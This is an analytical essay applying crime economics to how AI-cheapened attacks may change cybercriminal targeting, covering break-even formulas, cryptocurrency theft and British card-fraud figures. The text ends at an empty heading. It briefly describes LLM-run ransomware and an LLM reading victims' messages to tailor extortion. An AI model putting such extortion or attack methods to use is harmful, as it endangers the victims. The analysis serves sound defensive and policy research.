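# How cheaper AI-run attacks change whom cybercriminals target: predictions from crime economics tested on cases

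## How offenders choose targets, and how cryptocurrency is stolen

The economics of crime is the study of how offenders respond to the costs, rewards and risks of breaking the law. Economists and criminologists developed its main ideas between the 1960s and the 1980s, mostly by studying burglary, car theft and robbery, and others have since applied them to cybercrime. Artificial intelligence is now lowering the attack cost, which is the money and time an attacker spends to find a flaw and turn it into a working theft, and courts punish few cybercriminals. The same ideas can help predict whom thieves will rob next, and who the thieves will be, if the attack cost becomes low and punishment stays rare.

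Before AI, a shortage of skilled attackers probably limited the number of attacks. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that far more companies had exploitable weaknesses than trained attackers had time to exploit. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). On this view, many such firms escaped attack because robbing them wasn't worth a skilled attacker's time. How long that protection lasts depends on how offenders choose their targets.

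### Crime as a choice

Older theories of crime looked for something distinctive in the criminal, such as upbringing, inherited traits or alienation from society. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set all this aside. Gary Becker, an economist, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value the person puts on each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else, in this account, but face different benefits and costs. Becker wrote the expected utility of one offence as

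*EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)*

where *Y* is the income from the offence, including any thrill, *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and *U* converts money into satisfaction.

In a hypothetical case, a theft brings in $100,000 and carries a 1% chance of a conviction that the thief would pay $2 million to avoid. If the thief is indifferent to risk, the expected penalty is $20,000, which leaves an expected gain of $80,000. If the theft takes three months and a legal job would pay $30,000 over the same period, the theft pays better. At a 5% chance of conviction, the expected penalty rises to $100,000 and the expected gain falls to zero.

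Legal income matters a good deal in that calculation. Becker listed it among the influences on crime, and *Participation in Illegitimate Activities* (Isaac Ehrlich, 1973) made it central, with a model of people who divide their time between legal and illegal work according to what each pays. People with computer skills can earn money from either. Murphy and Stone suggest that well-paid software jobs have drawn away many people who could otherwise attack companies, and that cybercrime appeals more in countries without a large technology industry to hire them. Software owners also pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw instead of using it, so a person can earn legal income from the same discovery that a thief would exploit.

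In Becker's model, the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the sentence, as judges have long held, but only for people who like risk. Doubling the probability of conviction and halving the punishment leaves the expected penalty unchanged but makes the outcome less variable, so crime becomes less attractive only to them. Early statistical studies of seven serious crimes across American states found that the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, and Becker inferred that offenders in those states did, on balance, like risk. This evidence covers crimes such as murder, burglary and car theft under American courts, so it may not carry over to a hacker in a country that extradites nobody. That hacker's probability of conviction is close to zero, so even a very long sentence adds little to the expected penalty. Murphy and Stone nonetheless think that the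 threat of prosecution deters more attacks than a purely economic model would predict, because police have repeatedly traced and arrested the people behind especially damaging ones.

Few burglars do this arithmetic, and Becker denied that his approach required perfect knowledge or instant calculation. The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke built limits on knowledge and calculation into the theory. In their version, summarised in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), offenders act with a purpose but weigh only a few benefits and risks at a time, in a hurry and on poor information. They think about the immediate reward and the chance of being stopped on the spot, and much less about a sentence that may come later.

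Cornish and Clarke's version also requires analysts to study one narrow type of crime at a time. A joyrider, for example, wants a car with good acceleration, while a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and one who steals for resale avoids cars exotic enough for the police to notice. To learn how burglars choose, researchers have driven them around and asked why they would pick one house over another. Types of computer crime also need to be studied separately, because a group that extorts hospitals and a group that steals cryptocurrency may share tools but look for quite different victims.

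### Targets and guardians

In routine-activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all in the same place at the same time. A guardian is anyone or anything whose presence discourages or stops a crime. Felson and Clarke point out that guardians are usually neighbours, doormen and co-workers rather than police officers or security guards, and that they often guard without meaning to. For software, the guardian might be a security team, an automatic monitor or an outside researcher reading the code.

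Four properties make a target suitable: its value to the offender, its inertia (how heavy or awkward it is to move), its visibility, and how easily an offender can get to it. Cohen and Felson used most of these properties to explain the rise in burglary in the 1960s and 1970s. More women took full-time paid work, so more homes stood empty during the day, while transistors and plastics made household goods lighter. According to Felson and Clarke, the best predictor of the annual burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year. This is weak evidence, because almost anything that changed steadily over those two decades would have correlated with burglary too.

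A British study of lorry theft, which Felson and Clarke also describe, looks at guardians more directly. Over half of the thefts took place on industrial estates and under 1% in supervised lorry parks. These shares partly depend on where lorries park, but the thefts also clustered at night and on weekends, when few people were about.

Rational-choice theory explains who turns to crime and for what reward, and a lower attack cost changes the offender's calculation. Cohen and Felson's routine-activity theory takes the supply of motivated offenders as given and looks at opportunity, so crime can rise with the same number of offenders if targets multiply or guardians leave. An abandoned program that still holds money and that nobody watches is an opportunity in this sense, and it was one before AI made the flaw cheaper to find.

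It is unclear, though, what "the same place" means online. The criminologist Peter Grabosky saw cybercrime as largely familiar crime committed with new tools, and recommended routine-activity theory for analysing it. Majid Yar agreed only in part, concluding in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005) that the theory's core concepts carry over to a significant degree but that important differences remain between the virtual and physical worlds. The original theory explains crime by people and things converging in space and time, but a computer network lets an offender instantly reach strangers anywhere and affect thousands of them at once.

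Surveys of victims have not settled the dispute. In *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) judged earlier work inconclusive and used a sample of 9,161 people to test the effects of value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship separately. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) found that results across the field were still inconsistent. The difficulty seems smaller for theft from software. Anyone can reach a program on a public network at any time, so distance no longer separates likely targets from unlikely ones, but value, attack cost and the presence of a guardian still can.

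### Displacement, diffusion of benefits and entry

When a crime becomes harder or less profitable, some offenders respond by changing their target, place, method or type of crime, which is called displacement. After steering locks became standard on new cars in Britain in 1971, for example, thieves stole more of the older cars without them. Felson and Clarke also count a change of time, as when burglars switch from night to day.

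How much displacement we should expect depends on what causes crime, and *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, by Clarke and Weisburd, sets out the range of views. If crime comes from fixed dispositions, blocking an opportunity changes the pattern of crime but not its volume. Under routine-activity theory, fewer targets or more guardians should reduce crime, with no reason to expect it to move elsewhere. Rational-choice theory falls in between, predicting that offenders switch to another crime if it offers roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. Becker's model also allows for such switching, since the number of offences a person commits depends partly on the penalties for competing offences.

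The German helmet law illustrates the middle view. Once police began issuing on-the-spot fines to riders without helmets in 1980, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse stood out. By 1986 motorcycle thefts had fallen by about 100,000 a year, while car thefts had risen by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts had fallen, according to Felson and Clarke. Cars are harder to break into, and bicycles are less fun. Hesseling writes in *Displacement*, a review of the empirical research, that offenders shift most readily to targets they already know or to crimes that resemble the old one. By that reasoning, a thief who lives off software flaws would try other flawed software before learning to deceive a company's staff.

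Displacement is also hard to detect. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who imagined thwarted burglars switching to different crimes, some to robbery and others to cheque fraud or drug dealing. Even if they all kept offending, the effect would be indistinguishable from normal variation in crime rates.

Protecting some targets can also reduce crime against others nearby, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd divide it into deterrence, where offenders overestimate their risk of arrest, and discouragement, where the effort no longer seems worth the reward. When telephone companies introduced caller identification in parts of New Jersey, nuisance calls fell by about 20% although only 1 or 2% of customers had the device, because callers could not tell which customers had it. On a British housing estate, the authorities removed coin-fed gas and electricity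 meters from previously burgled homes, and burglary fell across the whole estate because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

Both examples depend on offenders not knowing which targets are protected. This may not hold for software, where an attacker with cheap automated tools can examine targets one by one.

Entry means that new people start committing this crime. Clarke and Weisburd cite a study of bus and subway robberies in New York in the 1970s, in which a few robbers showed that the crime was fairly safe and profitable and others copied them. A footnote in Becker suggests that such a rush might stop once newcomers have competed away the profit. If theft is a competitive industry, the thieves' time, equipment, likely time in prison and compensation for risk add up to roughly the value of what they take.

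Garg and Dev argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* that AI could encourage more people to enter cybercrime by reducing the technical skill a beginner needs and by producing better-written fraudulent messages, which bring in more money. They also expect existing gangs to take up more kinds of crime. Their position paper has no data on offenders.

### How cryptocurrency works and how thieves take it

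A cryptocurrency is a digital asset recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of payments that many computers maintain with no bank in charge. The record assigns assets to addresses. An ordinary address has a private key, a long secret number, and anyone who has the key can authorise payments from that address. The network checks that the key is right without checking who is using it. Some people keep their own keys, but many leave their assets with an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually holds the keys for its customers. A small number of keys can therefore control the savings of millions of people.

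Some blockchains, of which Ethereum is the best known, also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move assets automatically. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts instead of through a bank or broker. A lending contract, for instance, pools people's deposits and lends them to anyone who puts up enough collateral, and no employee reviews the loan. If the code overvalues the collateral, a borrower who notices can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay the loan, and the depositors lose the difference.

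The blockchain stores each contract as compiled machine instructions, which anyone can download but are hard to read. Many developers also publish the readable source code, and public websites check that the two versions match. An unverified contract is one whose developers have not published the source code. Withholding it raises the attack cost, but also keeps out honest researchers who might have found the flaw first.

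In a key or infrastructure compromise, thieves gain control of the secret keys, staff accounts or systems that authorise payments. This doesn't require a flaw in any smart contract. Thieves also target individual holders, by deception and sometimes by force.

A bank can often refund a fraudulent card payment, but ordinarily nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment once the network has confirmed it. In 2016, however, most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter its record to undo the theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Some companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can also freeze them, though a thief can usually avoid this by quickly exchanging the tokens for something else.

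Cryptocurrency comes close to ideal on the four properties of a suitable target. Anyone can look up the value at an address, the currency weighs nothing, and a thief can reach it from any country. It also has a market price, and a thief can swap one kind for another within minutes on markets that never close, whereas a burglar with a stolen television has to find a buyer and accept a fraction of its price. Cash-out, which means turning stolen assets into money the thief can spend without losing it or being caught, takes more care. Police and exchanges can follow the payments on the public record, and an exchange that recognises stolen funds may refuse to return them to the thief.

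That public record also makes these thefts unusually easy to measure. It shows the amount, time and addresses of every payment, even if the victim never tells the police, so researchers can compare thefts from large and small targets, which burglary statistics rarely allow. It does not show names, and a payment made with a stolen key looks like any other until the owner complains, so counts of thefts from smart contracts are more reliable than counts of thefts from individuals. Dollar totals can also mislead, because the price of the stolen coins can double within a year even if thieves take no more coins than before.

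## What the theories predict when attacks become cheap

When attacks cost less, some targets that were too small to bother with become worth robbing. The number depends on the break-even value, the least a target can hold for an attack on it to be profitable on average.

### The break-even value

Suppose a thief checks many targets for flaws at a cost of *c* each. Most checks find nothing, but a share *r* leads to a theft. The thief then needs 1/*r* checks per theft on average, so the attack cost of each theft is *c/r*.

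Getting away with the money costs something too. Cash-out has a fixed cost *k* per theft. The expected punishment is *qF*, the chance of punishment multiplied by what it would cost the thief, much as in Becker's model. Thieves also seldom keep everything they take, since launderers charge a commission and exchanges freeze some of the coins. A target worth *V* therefore brings in only *mV*, where *m* is the share the thief keeps. The attack pays when *mV* is greater than all these costs together, that is, when

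*V > (c/r + k + qF) / m*

If a thief pays $1 to check each target, succeeds once in 1,000 checks, keeps everything stolen and has no other costs, the break-even value of a successful theft is $1,000. If AI cuts the price of a check to 10 cents, the break-even value drops to $100. But if each successful theft also carries $5,000 in cash-out costs and expected punishment, the same price cut lowers the break-even value only from $6,000 to $5,100.

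Even if checking a target for flaws cost nothing, the threshold could not fall below (*k* + *qF*)/*m*. The thief in the earlier hypothetical case, with an expected punishment of $20,000, would ignore any target worth less than that, however cheap flaws became to find. For a thief in a country that extradites nobody, *qF* is close to zero, so cheaper checks can make smaller targets worth attacking until only the cost of cash-out keeps the threshold from falling further.

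An AI tool doesn't have to match a skilled human for this to happen. If it makes each check ten times cheaper but succeeds half as often, the attack cost per theft still falls from $1,000 to $200. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, make the same argument about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own: if failure is cheap, an attacker needs only a small share of successes. (The dollar figures here are invented; measured costs come later.)

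Imperfect defences lose much of their deterrent value as attempts get cheaper. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is profitable only if its benefit, multiplied by the chance of getting past the defender, exceeds its cost. A defence that blocks half of all attempts halves *r*, which doubles the attack cost per theft. When a check costs $1, the defence adds $1,000 to the break-even value, but at 10 cents a check it adds only $100.

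### Why thieves leave most targets alone

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used conditions like these to explain why so many people neglect security and come to no harm. Security advice traditionally assumes an attacker who will keep trying until something works. Herley (2016) objected in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that two billion internet users cannot all face such an attacker at once. Even two million attackers would be outnumbered 1,000 to one.

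Some attacks, such as spam and computer viruses, avoid the shortage because their cost barely grows with the number of victims. Most types of attack take some effort for each victim, though, and the attacker has to earn enough to justify it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker who knows the name may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

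The attacker also loses money on every wrong guess. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say they are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley calls a target viable if attacking it would make a profit. If each attack costs *C* and each viable target yields a net gain of *G*, attacking everybody is profitable only if the viable share of the population exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*). With one viable target in 100, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. This is the break-even condition rearranged, with the viable share in place of *r*.

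An attacker who cannot afford to attack everybody must pick victims by visible signs, such as where they live or work, and these signs are unreliable. Herley considers an attacker who earns nine times the cost of an attack from each success, and who can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each. If 10% of the population is viable, the attacker profits most by attacking about 82% of the viable people. If 1% is viable, the figure drops to 34%, because finding the rest would mean too many wasted attacks. So a tenfold fall in potential victims produces a 24-fold fall in actual ones. By Herley's formula, making each attack ten times cheaper would largely remove this protection, raising the 34% to about 80%.

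The scammers in Herley's title lose time when they guess wrong about a target. Sending an email about a Nigerian fortune costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence. A story that only the most gullible will believe screens out people who would later back out. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Scammers may be copying a format that once worked well, and newcomers may not be able to afford anything better.

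Even a successful break-in may earn nothing. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords has to recruit "mules", people who receive the money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits this kind of theft far more than the supply of passwords, which sell for a tiny fraction of what the accounts contain. In the formula, *k* is much larger than *c/r*, so cheaper hacking would change little. Cryptocurrency thieves don't need mules to make a payment irreversible, so a shortage of mules limits them less.

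### Many small victims or a few large ones

A thief who finds a flaw in a widely used program can rob everyone who runs it, so *V* becomes the total across all those victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools. The equation explains why criminals have mostly ignored programs with few users, even though these tend to be less well protected. A program with 10,000 users has 1,000 times fewer potential victims than one with 10 million, and attacking it is probably much cheaper, but not 1,000 times cheaper.

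Suppose each user is worth $1 to the thief, and the attack costs $1 million for the popular program and $50,000 for the obscure one. The thief would make $9 million from the popular program and lose $40,000 on the obscure one. If AI makes both attacks ten times cheaper, the thief would make $5,000 from the obscure program. The popular program is still far more profitable, so a thief with time for only one attack would never choose the obscure one.

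Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to raise the profit per victim. Attackers have had to choose between robbing millions of people in the same crude way and spending weeks on a single bank. Ransomware takes the first approach. It encrypts victims' files and demands payment for their return, which works on many people because most want their files back. An LLM could instead read each victim's messages and work out what that person would pay most to keep secret. The paper predicted less change for well-resourced groups that steal millions from a single victim, because the LLMs of early 2025 were worse than experts at finding flaws, but that reason weakens as the models improve.

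Whether cheap attacks endanger small targets or large ones depends on what limited the attackers before. If it was money, they were already robbing every target above the break-even value, and cheaper attacks lower that value, so smaller targets become worth robbing. If it was skilled time, attackers can rob only a few targets and will choose the richest. For example, a team with 1,000 skilled hours a year, whose thefts take 250 hours each regardless of size, will rob the four richest targets it can, and cheaper computing won't change that. If AI cuts the work to 25 hours per theft, the team can rob 40 targets, but it will still start with the richest and will turn to small ones only when it runs out of large ones.

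Carlini and colleagues treat time and money as interchangeable, which they admit is simplistic. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes prototype ransomware run by an LLM, predicts that smaller victims will become profitable once attacks no longer need skilled staff. By the reasoning above, they would become profitable immediately, but thieves might not get round to them for some time.

Total losses depend on how unequal the targets are. Wealth usually has a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few enormous holdings and many tiny ones. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* uses this to explain why attackers who spend effort on each victim ignore the vast majority of people. The table shows an invented population of flawed targets, with four times as many targets at each step down in value.

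| Value of each target | Number of targets | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 | $50 million |
| $5 million | 4 | $20 million |
| $500,000 | 16 | $8 million |
| $50,000 | 64 | $3.2 million |
| $5,000 | 256 | $1.28 million |
| $500 | 1,024 | $0.51 million |

At a break-even value of $1,000, thieves with enough time and money carry out 341 thefts worth $82.5 million, with a median of $5,000. At $100, they also rob the targets in the table's bottom row, so the number of thefts quadruples to 1,365 and the median falls to $500, but total losses rise by only 0.6%. If each theft also involves $5,000 of other costs, the break-even value falls from $6,000 to $5,100, and no more targets become worth robbing.

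These results depend on the shape of the distribution. If each step down brought ten times as many targets, every row would hold the same total, and adding the bottom row would raise losses by a fifth. The results also assume that thieves had already emptied the upper rows. If a shortage of skill had stopped them, cheaper attacks would also lead to more multi-million-dollar thefts, and total losses could rise a lot. A sharp rise in total losses would therefore suggest that a shortage of skill, rather than poor returns, had been protecting the large targets.

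### A shared stock of victims and flaws

The calculation so far has left out competition between thieves. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing, which means tricking people into giving away their passwords, to fishing in open waters. No phisher can keep others away from the victims, and money that one phisher takes is no longer available to the rest. More people take up phishing until the average phisher earns no more than he could elsewhere.

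Suppose an hour of phishing brings in $100 when hardly anyone does it, and $1 less for every 1,000 hours phishers work in total. If an hour costs them $40, mostly in lost wages, people keep joining until the total reaches 60,000 hours and an hour brings in only $40. Together they then take $2.4 million. If automation lowers the cost of an hour to $20, the total grows to 80,000 hours and the takings fall to $1.6 million. Phishing therefore earns less in total as it becomes easier. Herley says that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs" in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*.

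Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year, one-fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. Another study counted some 113,000 participants in an online market for stolen data. If they had split the $61 million equally, each would have made about $540. Herley and Florêncio warn that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The result also depends on phishers already working more hours than the number that maximizes their total takings, which is 50,000 in the example. If an hour of effort had cost $70, a fall to $50 would have raised total takings from $2.1 million to $2.5 million. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing was well past the peak because two-thirds of people had already received phishing emails. They allow for an exception where something keeps newcomers out, and the skill needed to find software flaws has probably done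 that. If AI removes that barrier, total losses should rise at first and fall only once thieves begin to crowd one another out.

Attackers can run out of flaws to exploit, though not of gullible people, because owners usually repair a flaw after someone has exploited it. A panelist quoted in Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* says that when a cheap new attack method appears, ransomware groups search the whole internet for vulnerable organisations and exhaust the supply within a couple of weeks. Defenders also reduce the number of exploitable flaws when they find and fix them first. Murphy and Stone summarise an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe about an unchanging program with a finite number of flaws. While both sides search only a little, extra searching by both helps the attacker, because the defender has probably not found the same flaw. When both search a lot, the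 defender can find every flaw.

Suppose attackers find 1% of the remaining flaws each month and defenders find another 1%. About half of all the flaws will end in theft, and the number remaining will take nearly three years to halve. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, about half of the flaws still end in theft, but the number remaining halves in three months. If only the attackers speed up tenfold, they get about 90% of the flaws. The attackers' share depends on how fast they are relative to the defenders, while the timing depends on the combined speed of both sides. Even if tools keep improving, we should expect a burst of thefts from old code followed by a decline, unless programmers keep adding new flaws. They may well do so, since *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that AI could also increase the amount of software in use.

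### Five predictions

The break-even formula predicts that cheaper attacks will make smaller targets worth attacking, so thefts will multiply and the typical loss will fall. If attack costs fell sharply and the median theft stayed the same or grew, that would be evidence against this prediction, provided the records included small thefts and allowed for changes in coin prices. Routine-activity theory gives no particular reason to expect a shift to small targets, because a small target with a capable guardian should stay safe however cheap the attack.

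Routine-activity theory instead makes the unwatched-target prediction, that thieves will first hit targets with flaws and no guardian, such as old or abandoned code. Finding that many robbed contracts were old would not confirm it, since most contracts may be old. The prediction fails if unwatched contracts are no more likely to lose money than watched ones that hold similar amounts. In rational-choice theory, a guardian only adds to the cost of an attack, and a big enough prize outweighs that cost. A guardian that stops nine attempts in ten raises the attack cost per theft from $100 to $1,000, which hardly matters to someone trying to steal $10 million. The theories therefore disagree most about rich targets with good security, which rational-choice theory predicts thieves will attack anyway.

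Together, Becker's and Ehrlich's models and the fishing analogy predict that cheaper attacks will draw in new and less skilled offenders until the expected profit is no better than their alternatives. Low costs particularly help beginners, because they can go broke before their first success. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 an attempt and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success each time. The attacker has a 60% chance of spending all the money without a success. At $2 an attempt, the same budget buys 5,000 tries, and that chance falls below 1%.

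If thefts multiply but the same few groups commit them, the entry prediction is wrong and routine-activity theory fits better. The entry prediction is also weakened if newcomers arrive but the average thief still earns far more than in legal work several years later. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625. Danger and poor information kept competitors away for a time, but the unusual profits disappeared within four years. Average earnings may mislead, because Garg and Dev expect a few large criminal organisations to supply AI tools to everyone else, and those suppliers could grow rich while their customers earn very little.

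The size of the entry effect is hard to predict. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine security experts estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about the chance of success at each step.

The displacement prediction is that attackers turn to staff, keys and individuals as software flaws are fixed or used up. Rational-choice theory predicts this switch if the alternatives are about as good, while routine-activity theory predicts that crime will fall. AI also makes deception cheaper, so a test of displacement must consider when thefts by deception rise. If they rise while software flaws are still plentiful, lower costs explain the rise better than displacement does. If thefts through software flaws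 fall and no other kind of theft rises, the displacement prediction looks wrong, although the thieves may have scattered without a visible trace, like Pease's burglars.

The remaining-cost prediction is that once finding flaws is cheap, criminals will choose targets based on the costs that remain, such as cash-out and the risk of punishment. This follows from the formula because when *c/r* is near zero, only *k*, *qF* and *m* separate two targets of equal value. Golden Gate Institute likewise expects that automating one step of an attack will leave other steps, such as money laundering, as the bottleneck. Some criminals already choose victims this way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* mentions that Russian groups have built ransomware that spares computers with a Russian-language keyboard. They presumably do this to avoid trouble with the police at home.

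This prediction would be weaker if thieves were as willing to take tokens that a company can freeze as tokens that nobody can freeze, or if they ignored which countries prosecute. Under both theories, thieves should avoid assets that are hard to cash out, which in routine-activity terms have high inertia. The theories differ over punishment, because routine-activity theory deals with guardians on the spot and barely covers a trial years later. The prediction also limits the one about smaller targets, because the greater the expenses and risks that remain, the less the threshold can fall.

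### Habit, poor information and defenders who react

Many attackers seem slow to change their methods, which could limit the effect of cheaper attacks. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that mass attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws listed in public databases. They argue that building a new attack has a large upfront cost, so attackers keep using an old one until too many victims have installed the update that blocks it, which can take more than six months. They tested the model on two million records of attacks from the security company Symantec and found that mass attackers did prefer simple flaws and were slow to take up new ones. If cost causes this habit, it should weaken as new attacks become cheaper to build, although an attacker whose old method still works has no reason to hurry.

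Poor information is a more serious problem for the entry prediction. Herley and Florêncio think that stories of easy money keep attracting people to phishing even when it pays less than a legal job, and that some experienced phishers make a living selling tools to these newcomers. Small errors of judgement can be ruinous. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the number of viable victims tenfold and the gain from each fivefold, is too confident about identifying them, and earns almost 7,000 times less than expected. Too many people may therefore enter, with beginners rushing in after a famous theft and many leaving later, so a single year of data could easily mislead.

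*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts criminals, who spread their efforts over many poorly defended targets, with states that prepare to disrupt another country's financial system and hardly care about the expense. The break-even formula does not describe these states, though it may still apply to a state that steals for money.

Every attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the method and block it, so an attacker who tries more often may lose a good method sooner. Murphy and Stone report that companies that neglect security tend to increase their spending on it sharply after a successful attack. In the formula, *r* then falls along with *c*, and the two changes may roughly cancel out. A flat number of thefts could therefore mean that AI has not made attacks much cheaper, or that defenders have kept up. We would need records of failed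 attempts to tell which.

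## Chip cards and the move of card fraud to online shopping

Payment cards offer a good test of the displacement prediction. When banks added chips, cards became much harder to copy, but stolen card numbers stayed about as easy to use online or over the phone. If offenders respond to how hard one crime is compared with another, some of the people who copied cards should have switched to using stolen numbers. Online fraud rose in both Britain and the United States as chips spread, but online shopping was also growing, so fraud might have risen even if nobody had switched.

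### What a chip stops

A magnetic stripe gives every shop the same card number, expiry date, holder's name and hidden security code. A thief who records these data can write them onto a blank card, and a shop's terminal cannot tell the copy from the original. A chip holds a secret key that the terminal cannot read, and uses it to compute a new code for each payment, which the bank can check. A thief cannot reuse a code recorded from an earlier payment, and nobody can make a working copy of the chip without the key.

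The chip plays no part in an online purchase. The shopper types in the card number, the expiry date and a security code printed on the card, and anyone who knows these can do the same. The industry calls this card-not-present or remote fraud. It requires somewhat different data from counterfeiting a card, because the printed code is not on the stripe. As Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues explain in *Swiped*, a thief who has just the stripe data can buy online only from shops that don't check the printed code. Criminals who switch to online fraud therefore usually need a new source of stolen data.

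British banks introduced a PIN for shop purchases along with the chip. The PIN guards against a different crime, the use of a real card stolen from a wallet or the post. Banks also left the magnetic stripe on cards so that they would work in older terminals, but copied stripes worked there too.

### Britain after chip and PIN

British banks switched to chip and PIN between 2003 and 2006. From 14 February 2006, shops could turn away customers who didn't use a PIN, according to Finextra's *Chip and PIN boasts 31% drop in counterfeit card fraud*. The table shows the industry's own figures for fraud losses on British cards. The 2004 figures come from Electronic Payments International, and those for later years come from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011).

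| Losses on British cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 |
| Cards stolen from the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Accounts opened or taken over in another person's name | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 |

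The PIN seems to have worked well. By 2008, losses on lost and stolen cards had halved, and losses on cards stolen from the post had fallen by 86%. Counterfeiting fell by a quarter at first, but by 2008 it was well above its level before chip cards were introduced.

Most of the new counterfeit cards were for use abroad. Criminals copied magnetic stripes in Britain and used the copies in countries that had not yet adopted chips, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* (the British payments industry's association). Losses abroad nearly doubled from £117 million in 2006 to £230 million in 2008. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) suggest that this fraud took a while to grow because criminals needed time to realise that PINs are easier to steal when people type them in every shop. With a copied stripe and the PIN, a thief could withdraw cash from a foreign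 machine.

Losses abroad then fell to £94 million in 2010 as more countries installed chip terminals, though banks had also improved their fraud detection. By 2020, counterfeit losses of all kinds were down to £8.7 million, according to Statista's *Value of annual counterfeit losses on UK-issued debit and credit cards*. The rise and fall in losses abroad is the clearest sign of displacement in the British figures, because changes in how much people travelled could hardly have doubled those losses in two years and then more than halved them in the next two.

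### Did fraud move online or grow with shopping?

The evidence on remote fraud is weaker, and APACS gave two explanations for the rise. In 2005 it said chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005). Two years later it attributed a further increase to the growing popularity of internet shopping, as *UK card fraud on the rise* reported.

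If chips pushed many fraudsters online, remote fraud should have grown faster once chips were in use. It was already growing by 24% in 2004, in proportion to the number of remote purchases, according to Professional Security's *Credit Card Fraud Up*. Growth then slowed to 21% in 2005 and 16% in 2006, as PINs became compulsory. It jumped to 37% in 2007 and dropped to 13% in 2008. The jump could reflect fraudsters moving online after a delay, since counterfeiters also took about two years to move abroad, but one year's figure is weak evidence.

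Remote fraud also grew more slowly than online shopping between 2001 and 2008, rising by 243% while online spending rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Remote fraud per pound of online spending therefore fell by about 45%. This exaggerates the improvement, because the fraud figure includes phone and mail orders and the spending figure does not. From 2008 to 2013, however, remote fraud fell from £328 million to £301 million while online spending rose to £91 billion, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Anti-fraud technology keeping UK card fraud losses at bay*.

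A falling rate means that a smaller share of online spending was lost to fraud, but it doesn't rule out displacement. Banks and shops were also getting better at detecting fraud, and the rate might have fallen faster if no criminals had switched from copying cards to online fraud.

Some of the fall after 2008 may also come from how losses were counted. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* points out that the industry's figures leave out losses that banks refuse to refund. Banks had introduced passwords for online purchases, and some changed their terms to make customers responsible for any payment that used one. Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, also suspected that banks were pushing more of the losses onto shops and cardholders.

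### The American switch of 2015

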